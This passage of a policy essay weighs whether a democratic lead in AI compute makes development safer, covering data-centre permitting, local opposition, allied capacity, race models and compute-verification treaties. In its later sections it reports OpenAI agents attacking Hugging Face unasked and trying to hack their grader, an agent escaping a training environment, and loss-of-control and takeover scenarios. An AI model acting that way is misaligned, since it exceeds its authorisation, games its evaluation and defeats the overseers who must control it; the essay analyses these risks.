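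The quickest remedy is to generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power, and turbines are in short supply. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028. Gas also pollutes. At its Colossus site in Tennessee, xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and a gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Solar panels with batteries avoid these emissions but need a lot of land.

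Congress has adopted part of this programme. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes permit rules under four environmental laws and gives the federal government more authority over interstate power lines (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law*, 2026). It also requires new AI data centres to cover the electricity costs they add (Associated Press, *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays*, 2026). Environmental groups were divided over the bill (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026). Faster permits help wind farms and power lines as well as gas plants, but a shorter review is more likely to miss damage to a river or habitat.

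The new law leaves most decisions about data centres to states and local governments, since these buildings rarely need a federal permit. It will help mainly by bringing more power to the grid.

### Local opposition

Many of those local governments have been refusing data centres. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that researchers linked to the University of Virginia reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in 45 states. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local ballot measures. They approved 33 of the 34 that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. In a Gallup survey in March, 71 percent of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area.

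People worry most about electricity bills and water, but also about noise and pollution. Some projects are enormous compared with the places that would host them. The Stratos Project, planned for a rural valley in Utah, would use twice as much electricity as the whole state does now, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

It is unclear how much local opposition has slowed construction. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cites figures from the research group Data Center Watch showing that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But SemiAnalysis reviewed the projects individually and found that most moratoriums came too late or didn't cover the site. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, only 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be late, while SemiAnalysis expected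 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*).

Both counts may be right, because a project that loses a vote this year might not have opened until 2029. Developers can also move to a friendlier county, which has so far been one of America's advantages, but that may become harder. New York has paused the largest new data centres statewide, and the SemiAnalysis figures exclude a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, which approved gas turbines for OpenAI's Abilene site in eleven days.

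This opposition is awkward for the argument that democracies should lead, because one reason to trust them with AI is that their citizens can refuse things. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the Chinese system can override local opposition and approve projects quickly. If democracies must do the same to keep up, they give up some of what the lead was meant to protect. In May, the Guardian opinion article *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (2026) argued that the movement is about whether ordinary people have a say in fundamental decisions. A planning meeting may be one of the few places where people who want slower or safer AI can vote on it.

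The votes don't show that Americans want to stop building altogether. Gallup asked about people's own area, and someone can oppose a data centre nearby but welcome one in another state. Members of Congress from both parties also passed the permit law. Local and national majorities often disagree about airports and prisons too, and a democracy needs a way to settle such disputes that doesn't always favour the neighbours.

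A local refusal to host a data centre helps China only if enough places refuse that American chips have nowhere to run. If a county in Virginia refuses one, the Nvidia chips meant for it will probably go to Texas, Norway or Abu Dhabi, and export controls will still apply. Supporters of rapid building sometimes say that local refusals help Beijing directly. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims that every server farm the United States doesn't build is one that China "gets to build first". But China is limited by its supply of chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that it has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly produce.

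Phillips-Robins and colleagues want developers to win people over with better terms. Some voters have asked for them. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees from developers in return for tax breaks, and voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, demanded a vote on any project above $450 million at a former car factory. Money won't satisfy people who fear that AI will take their jobs, but it can help considerably with electricity bills.

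### What the allies contribute

The United States has most of the compute in democracies. In 2025 it had about three quarters of the world total and nearly nine-tenths of the compute outside China, while the EU had less than 5 percent. V-Dem no longer rates the United States as a liberal democracy, and allies that might hope to balance its government have little compute to do so.

This is unlikely to change soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Because other countries are also building, Europe's share would still be only slightly above 5 percent. The United States would have a little under 70 percent, China about 15 and the rest of the world 11. The forecast measures compute by power use, which overstates China's share because its chips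 need more electricity for the same work. If the forecast is roughly right, most compute will stay in democracies until 2031, and nearly all of that will be in the United States.

The allies' strengths include Japanese chipmaking equipment and South Korean chip factories, as well as ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Australia and Canada have critical minerals, and several allies have spare power or money to invest. Norway's state fund alone is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but a coalition with Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India would generate well over China's total.

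Using this strength to bargain with Washington is difficult. If the Dutch government held back ASML's machines, it would first hurt the company and its Taiwanese customers, and some foreign chipmaking machines contain American technology. So far, Washington has applied most of the pressure, as with the MATCH Act. Europe 2031 suggests the milder approach of using Europe's place in the supply chain to get more American-made chips. It also predicts that having plenty of its own compute would make Europe less likely to be cut off, because foreign governments would fear the consequences. That protection is only indirect, since servers in Paris wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026.

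The American version of the coalition is Pax Silica, a Trump administration initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. The administration says it will create an investment consortium and has floated a goal of $1 trillion in joint investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but suspect that its data centre plans focus on the Gulf. They want a wider network, with joint work on minerals and quick approval for investments between allies.

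Some middle-sized countries are considering a coalition without the United States. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), prepared by research institutes in Canada and Europe, argues that "AI bridge powers" could build competitive frontier models by pooling compute, talent and data. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have already moved to California, so it overstates the talent available.

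Compute is the harder problem. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, as many as were already running at the Abilene data centre in December 2025. By June 2026, construction hadn't started on any of them. A joint project could probably produce a good model some way behind the frontier, and that might be enough for governments that mainly want one Washington can't switch off.

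A project run by middle powers wouldn't automatically be more democratic. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, notes that Canada has formed a technology alliance with Germany but still has no functioning AI law. It argues that countries can't offer a democratic alternative abroad while weakening protections at home.

### Building in the Gulf monarchies

In Carnegie's model, the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, builds data centres fastest. Its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve data centres first, and Gulf governments have money, land and few opponents. According to CNAS, a 2025 agreement with the United States provides for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

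One argument for building data centres in the Gulf is that Chinese companies may supply the region if American ones don't, and Washington would then lose the chance to set conditions. Another is that Gulf sites can serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. CNAS favours these partnerships but wants safeguards, and would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

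The risks became clear in March 2026, when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's state news agency said the country's armed forces had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the US military. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a short war would make the Emirati site worth 1.7 percent less than the American one, and a long war 7.8 percent less, putting it in sixth place. Their long-war scenario assumes that insurance costs 1 percent of the investment each year. They also cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5 percent of the insured value. If rates stayed near that level, the loss would be much larger.

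The Gulf also produces too little electricity to replace the United States as a site for data centres. Its countries together generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

Even without a war, the Gulf fits badly with the rest of the argument. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of Gulf governments' close ties to China and their wish to use AI for surveillance. They also argue that hosting data centres gives a country influence over how AI develops. If so, each campus in Abu Dhabi gives some of that influence to an authoritarian government. Supporters can reply that American companies and export licences keep Washington in charge, but that would mean a data centre in Germany doesn't give Germans much influence either, and allies would have less reason to join the coalition. The best defence of Gulf projects is the more modest claim that they may be acceptable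 for running models that are already widely available, under strict licences, as long as they remain a small share of the total.

### Whether building faster can avoid speeding up AI

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call for a relative shift towards democracies, "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout". Someone who thinks that AI is already advancing too quickly to be safe might therefore support the shift but oppose an acceleration.

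Whether faster permits and grid connections can shift compute towards democracies without increasing the total depends on what limits construction. Europe 2031 argues that chips are the limit. TSMC and its suppliers are already making as many as they can, so a faster permit in France only changes where some of them go. If that is right, total compute hardly changes, but the shift towards democracies is also small. In the paper's more ambitious scenario, Europe triples its share of compute to 15 percent by 2031, while the United States loses about nine percentage points and China about one and a half. Europe would become a good deal more independent, but the combined share of democracies would rise by only a point or two.

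Now suppose that power is the limit, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues often suggest. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that his company's biggest problem is power. Then faster connections let companies run chips that would otherwise sit in warehouses, and total compute rises. The share in democracies rises too, but slowly, because they already have most of it. If democracies have 80 units of compute and everyone else has 20, a fifth more building in democracies gives them

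96 / (96 + 20) ≈ 83 percent

of the total. They have added 16 units to gain less than three percentage points. Moving three units from other countries to democracies would have had the same effect on the share without adding any compute.

So Carnegie's domestic remedies are likely either to shift compute mostly from one democracy to another or to speed up the whole buildout. Some clearly speed up the whole buildout. Encouraging manufacturers to make more transformers and turbines removes a bottleneck for everyone who can buy them, and higher returns on data centres give chipmakers a reason to build more factories. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes the new American permit law as a major boost to the AI boom.

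Phillips-Robins and colleagues could answer that their recommendations should be compared with a future in which local opposition slows construction in democracies while China keeps building. Faster permits in Finland might then only replace data centres that Virginia refuses, without raising the total. That is possible, but no one can know in advance how much construction the opposition will prevent. If it prevents little, the recommendations include no limit that would stop the total from rising.

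One of their proposals does fit the stated aim. They suggest that the United States could give coalition members better access to advanced chips on negotiated terms. When chips are scarce, this would send more of them to Canada or Japan instead of the Gulf without increasing the world's supply. Export controls on China also change countries' shares without adding to the total. A government that wanted the shift but feared the acceleration would therefore rely mainly on rules about who gets chips. It could still speed up power connections if it limited how much new capacity it approved each year.

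## Whether a lead makes AI development safer

If American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, American companies could use those months to test their models, fix the faults and still be first. This is the safety half of the fourth premise, that a clear lead gives time for safety and strength in negotiation. If it is right, export controls are a safety policy as well as a way to stay ahead.

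### The argument for a head start

A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for, would ease the pressure that a close race puts on companies to skip tests and on governments to avoid regulating. Amodei gave a simple version of the argument to ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months of that making its AI safe and still be ahead. If the United States and China are level, Americans have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination. He called this a guess and said it might not work out.

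Amodei also pointed out that a lead can be widened by going faster or by holding the rival back. Suppose an American company will reach some dangerous ability in January 2028 and a Chinese one in September, eight months later. Export controls that delay the Chinese company until March 2029 raise the lead to 14 months. The American company could also get 14 months by hurrying and reaching the ability in July 2027. But then its safety researchers would have six months less to prepare, and the company would have to wait six months to give them that time back. The argument therefore supports chip controls better than building data centres faster.

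Anthropic's leaders don't think a lead is enough. Clark (2025), another of the company's founders, told a House committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition affects safety. They were writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In their model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

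score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.8 and the follower 0.6, so the lead is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 percent chance of success, worth 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Overtaking pays, so the leader has to cut its safety too. When the leader is down to 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 either way and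 has no reason to overtake. In general,

leader's safety = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. In this example the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A lead of 0.05 would raise it to 90 percent, and a lead of 0.5 would remove it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. A team that knows only its own capability c chooses a safety level of c ÷ (en − e + 1). A team that doesn't know even that chooses μ ÷ (en). Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. When μ is small, the formulas are:

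- no team knows any capability: 1 − μ ÷ (en)
- each team knows its own: 1 − μn ÷ ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))
- all teams know all capabilities: 1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1))

With μ = 1, the model gives these risks. (The two results for shared knowledge at an enmity of 0.5 need a longer formula.)

| Teams and enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
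| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, because in a larger field the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Knowing where rivals stand tends to raise it, since a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The risk also depends on μ, which measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams with full knowledge and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 67 to 23 percent.

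### How large a lead would have to be

The model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead makes the leader safer, up to a point. One unit on its scale is what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 1, if full precautions take a year, a 12-month lead leaves time for all of them and a longer lead adds nothing. If they take three years, even a 24-month lead leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster. Nobody knows how long they would take. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

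Enmity is more of a problem for Anthropic's argument. Halving it improves safety as much as doubling the lead does, and doubling both would leave safety unchanged. In the two-team example, the leader had to cut its safety because the follower minded losing so much. So if chip controls widen the American lead but also convince Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable, the two effects work against each other.

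Some of the model's assumptions also make a large lead look safer than it may be. They have the leader use all of its spare lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning more easily, whereas a real company can sell more and a real government may want a wider margin. The model also ends the race when the first AI is built, but another developer may build a similar one eight months later, and a careless follower can still cause a disaster. Finally, the model assumes that a team with enough time can always make its AI completely safe. If nobody has found a way to control very powerful AI, a lead of any size won't remove the risk.

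### A country's lead and a company's lead

The race model compares the leader with its closest rival, whichever country that rival is in. Suppose an American company, A, is eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only one month ahead of its American rival, B. A's testers want three months to examine a new model.

| | A's lead over B | America's lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 1 month | 8 months |
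| Only A waits | B leads by 2 months | 7 months |
| A and B both wait | 1 month | 5 months |

If only A waits to test its model, B releases an untested model two months before A releases a tested one. America is still well ahead of China, but A has lost its lead over B and the public has gained little safety. If both wait, A keeps that lead and America is still five months ahead of China.

The formula gives the same answer. If full precautions take six months and enmity is 0.5, an eight-month lead over China is more than A needs for complete safety. But if B is only a month behind, A's safety level falls to (1/6) ÷ 0.5, or about 33 percent. A national lead therefore makes development safer only if some rule or agreement also binds the leader's domestic rivals.

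Amodei made much the same point to ChinaTalk. One law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, so each knows that the others are taking the same precautions, but no such law covers both the United States and China. Companies could also agree among themselves. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer and the other developers pause the relevant work until they have adequate safeguards. Such agreements may breach competition law, which generally forbids rivals from holding back products together, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government help.

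A law also has to cover the right models, and a compute threshold meant to bind the leading companies could miss several of their best ones. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models may still fall under California's law, depending on how McCandlish counted later training.

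Rivalry between companies already limits what outsiders can learn about safety. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

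### If nobody can control the winner's AI

*The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark's reply to the entente strategy, argues that no one would win a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Tegmark calls it a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building a superintelligence than to knowing how to control it. If a democracy built one that it couldn't control, its own citizens would lose along with everyone else.

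*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against one. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. But an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. In theory, people are also most likely to lose control of an AI when it improves very quickly. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

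Supporters of a lead reply that a rival would build the same AI anyway and take less care. Anthropic notes that only three of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

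Those differences are serious, but they are about misuse. A model can refuse to help a terrorist and still act against its developer's wishes. In the most alarming case of this in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The United States was already ahead of China at the time of the attack, and its lead did not make OpenAI careful enough.

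The reply also depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. Let a be the chance that a leader in a hurry causes a disaster, b the higher chance that a rival does if it builds first, and q the chance that the rival builds at all if the leader holds back. Counting only this danger, leading is safer if

a < q × b

If a is 10 percent and b is 30 percent, leading is safer when q is above one in three. If rushing raises a to 20 percent, q has to be above two in three. The percentages are invented to illustrate how the competition that makes the reply attractive can also weaken it by making the leader more dangerous. The comparison also assumes that the first superintelligence would stop the second. If it didn't, the leader's risk would be added to the rival's.

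The value of q is probably close to 1 for the next generation of models, because Chinese developers are already trying to build it. Its value for superintelligence is harder to guess. Chinese developers have much less compute and learn partly from American models, so an American pause would slow them too. Katzke and Futerman argue that well-informed governments would prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and would race only if they expected others to. If so, q depends partly on what the US government does.

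### Whether a lead could provoke an attack

Nuclear powers avoid war largely because each can retaliate after an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China believed an American AI would take away its ability to retaliate, it might attack before the AI was ready. China could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed small.

On this account, a country can race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. A 24-month lead would end the rivals' hope of winning, and secrecy is unlikely because analysts can track data centres by satellite. By this reasoning, the commanding lead that Anthropic wants is more likely to provoke an attack than the close race it fears.

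Anthropic expects the opposite. In its better scenario for 2028, America's overwhelming advantage deters aggression. Both views could be right, since an advantage may invite attacks while it is growing and deter them once it exists. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't just stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and why anyone assumes that America would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

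The danger of war depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly. If AI changes armies gradually, as Jeffrey Ding expects, a year's lead would not threaten China's survival, and China would have little reason to risk a war over it. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore strong against Amodei's 2024 hope for military superiority but weaker against a policy of staying some months ahead. Sabotage seems more plausible than open war because it demands less of the attacker, who can also deny it.

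### Whether the leaders slow down

Events in late 2026 tested whether leaders use their position to be cautious. In September, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

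OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models the same month, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits for the industry, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. He wanted to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

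perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would not go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

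OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people and proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

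Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only what a model learns from predicting text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through further reinforcement learning.

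The two companies' exchange of figures is unusual, and the race model suggests that it could help or hurt. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent when teams that knew only their own capabilities learn each other's. With higher enmity and a larger μ, learning each other's capabilities raises the risk. But the model doesn't include agreements, and companies can't agree on a limit without some common measure.

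Both companies made some sacrifices on their own but made the larger ones depend on their rivals, as the example of A and B would predict. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute and the share of its research that AI does, and adds that these figures would probably change if companies coordinated.

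Anthropic also kept building new models. Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November one is well ahead of the company's best public model. Amodei's proposal allows training to continue, so this is consistent with it, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company has more power to spread good practices but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic can encourage good practices from second place. He judges that the company sometimes makes sacrifices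 to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

A government could bind all the companies at once, and Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require independent tests and limit how fast AI can build its own successors. The White House has given mixed signals. In September, President Trump posted against the slowdown, and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The later White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to Anthropic's outside evaluators.

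The size of the American lead seems to have had little influence on these proposals. In May, Anthropic described a lead of 12 to 24 months as the way to make caution possible. By September, faster progress and a frightening incident had changed Amodei's mind, and he wanted to slow down even though published estimates still put the lead at about eight months or less.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give companies time without America losing its lead. That is hard to reconcile with the extra year or two he hopes to gain. If China kept its pace, a one-year delay would erase an eight-month lead, and tighter chip controls would probably extend that lead to a year at most. The lead might shrink by less than a month for each month of delay, because slower American progress would also slow developers who learn from American models. Even so, America would probably lose its lead during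 a delay of a year or two unless China also slowed down.

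## Whether a lead helps or hinders agreement with China

An agreement with China would let American companies slow down without losing their lead. Anthropic claims that talks on AI safety go best when the United States is far ahead, and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. This is the other half of the fourth premise, strength in negotiation. Anthropic doesn't explain why China would accept such terms, but it may have some of the usual reasons for accepting a bargain.

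### What a lead does to the bargain

A country that is far ahead in AI can offer more and threaten more in a negotiation. The United States could sell China better chips, open its models to Chinese companies, or share methods for testing and controlling AI. It can also withhold chips for longer and stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. China would accept a deal if it expected to do worse without one.

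A simple model shows what a lead adds. Suppose that leadership in AI is worth 1 to the country that ends up with it. If the race goes on, there is a chance d that a disaster leaves both countries with nothing. Otherwise America wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p. An agreement removes the danger and divides the value, with a share x for China. China gains from the deal if

x > (1 − p)(1 − d)

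and America gains if

x < 1 − p(1 − d)

With a 20 percent chance of disaster and an even race, both countries gain from any deal that gives China a share between 0.40 and 0.60. If America has a 90 percent chance of winning, the range drops to between 0.08 and 0.28. The lead gets America much better terms, as Anthropic expects. But the range is 0.20 wide in both cases, the same as the chance of disaster, so fear of disaster makes a deal possible with or without the lead. If a lead also makes AI development safer, both sides have less to gain from an agreement.

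The two governments also have to agree roughly on who is winning. Suppose America puts its chances at 90 percent while China puts its own at 40. China wants at least 0.32 and America will give at most 0.28, so they reach no deal. Something like this may be happening with chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests it expects its own industry to catch up. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter.

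### Why either side might refuse

A limit on training would stop Chinese developers from catching up while America kept its better models and its larger stock of chips. China would also have to trust a stronger country to keep its word for years. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once inspections worked. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while America still had the bombs, and tested one of its own in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

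Weaker countries do sometimes accept a lasting disadvantage. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons, in return for civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament talks. But few of them were close to building a bomb, and many had a nuclear ally to protect them. China has no such ally in AI and is only months behind, so its position is more like the Soviet Union's.

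The leading country may also see no need to bargain. In September 2026, President Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A larger lead would probably make a president who reasons this way less willing to accept limits.

In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding welcomes Anthropic's wish for talks with China but argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if devices on chips turn out to be useful for checking an agreement. A device that reports a chip's location helps American officials catch smugglers, and inspectors could use the same device to check a treaty. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust it for that purpose if the United States had first used it to enforce export controls. In September,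 an American industry group that includes Nvidia told Congress that mandatory tracking would strengthen the perception that American products can't be trusted. The group's members have a commercial interest in opposing tracking, but Chinese buyers may well react as it predicts.

The controls also push Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips, which would carry an American-designed device only if Beijing agreed. Ding grants that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but he objects that Anthropic doesn't mention it.

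### How compute could make an agreement checkable

Neither government would rely on the other's promise alone, but large training runs are hard to hide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that the supply chain behind them is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

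Inspectors could start with a register. Each advanced chip would get a unique number at the factory, and its owners would report every sale. Inspectors would then visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If a share f of the chips has gone missing and the inspectors check n of them,

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Say China has registered a million chips and moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, to a secret site. Inspectors who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

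How often inspectors would have to visit depends on the limit on training compute. If the 10,000 missing chips were H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than nine months, so monthly inspections would probably catch it in time. The same chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a run of that size could finish between monthly visits.

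Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve its puzzle in time may be in use for an unreported training run. Inspectors learn only whether the chip is in use, which protects business and military secrets. Later, devices built into the chips could report the chips' location or show that nobody has tampered with them.

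A register can't track chips that were never entered on it. China already has smuggled chips that their owners are unlikely to declare, and its own factories make more chips every month. A reliable count would therefore need inspectors at Huawei and its suppliers as well as at data centres, and the Chinese government might fear that the inspectors would tell Washington about China's weak points.

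### What the proposals would ask of China

Belfield proposes four institutions. The first is a set of domestic rules that would require companies to report and assess large training runs in advance and submit to data centre audits and independent tests. The second, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would turn these national rules into common standards, check that countries met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The fourth is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together. Once running, the partnership would seek agreements with adversaries.

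The agency would require a lot of China, but it could start small. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members have since joined. Critics reply that governments agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons and don't yet agree on those of AI. Belfield expects joint testing of new models to provide the missing evidence of AI's dangers.

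Access to chips is the main reward in Belfield's scheme, which is a weakness if China would rather make its own. China's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests that offering older chips would win few concessions, but the US has never offered Blackwell chips, which China might value more.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligence could kill everyone, proposed a far stricter agreement. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the proposed limit. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but not train new frontier models.

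Monitoring would have to extend to universities and small firms, because a hundred H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about three days. The treaty also has to restrict research, because better methods would otherwise defeat the limit. Research is much harder to monitor than the number of chips. If better methods halved the compute needed every eight months, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what now takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

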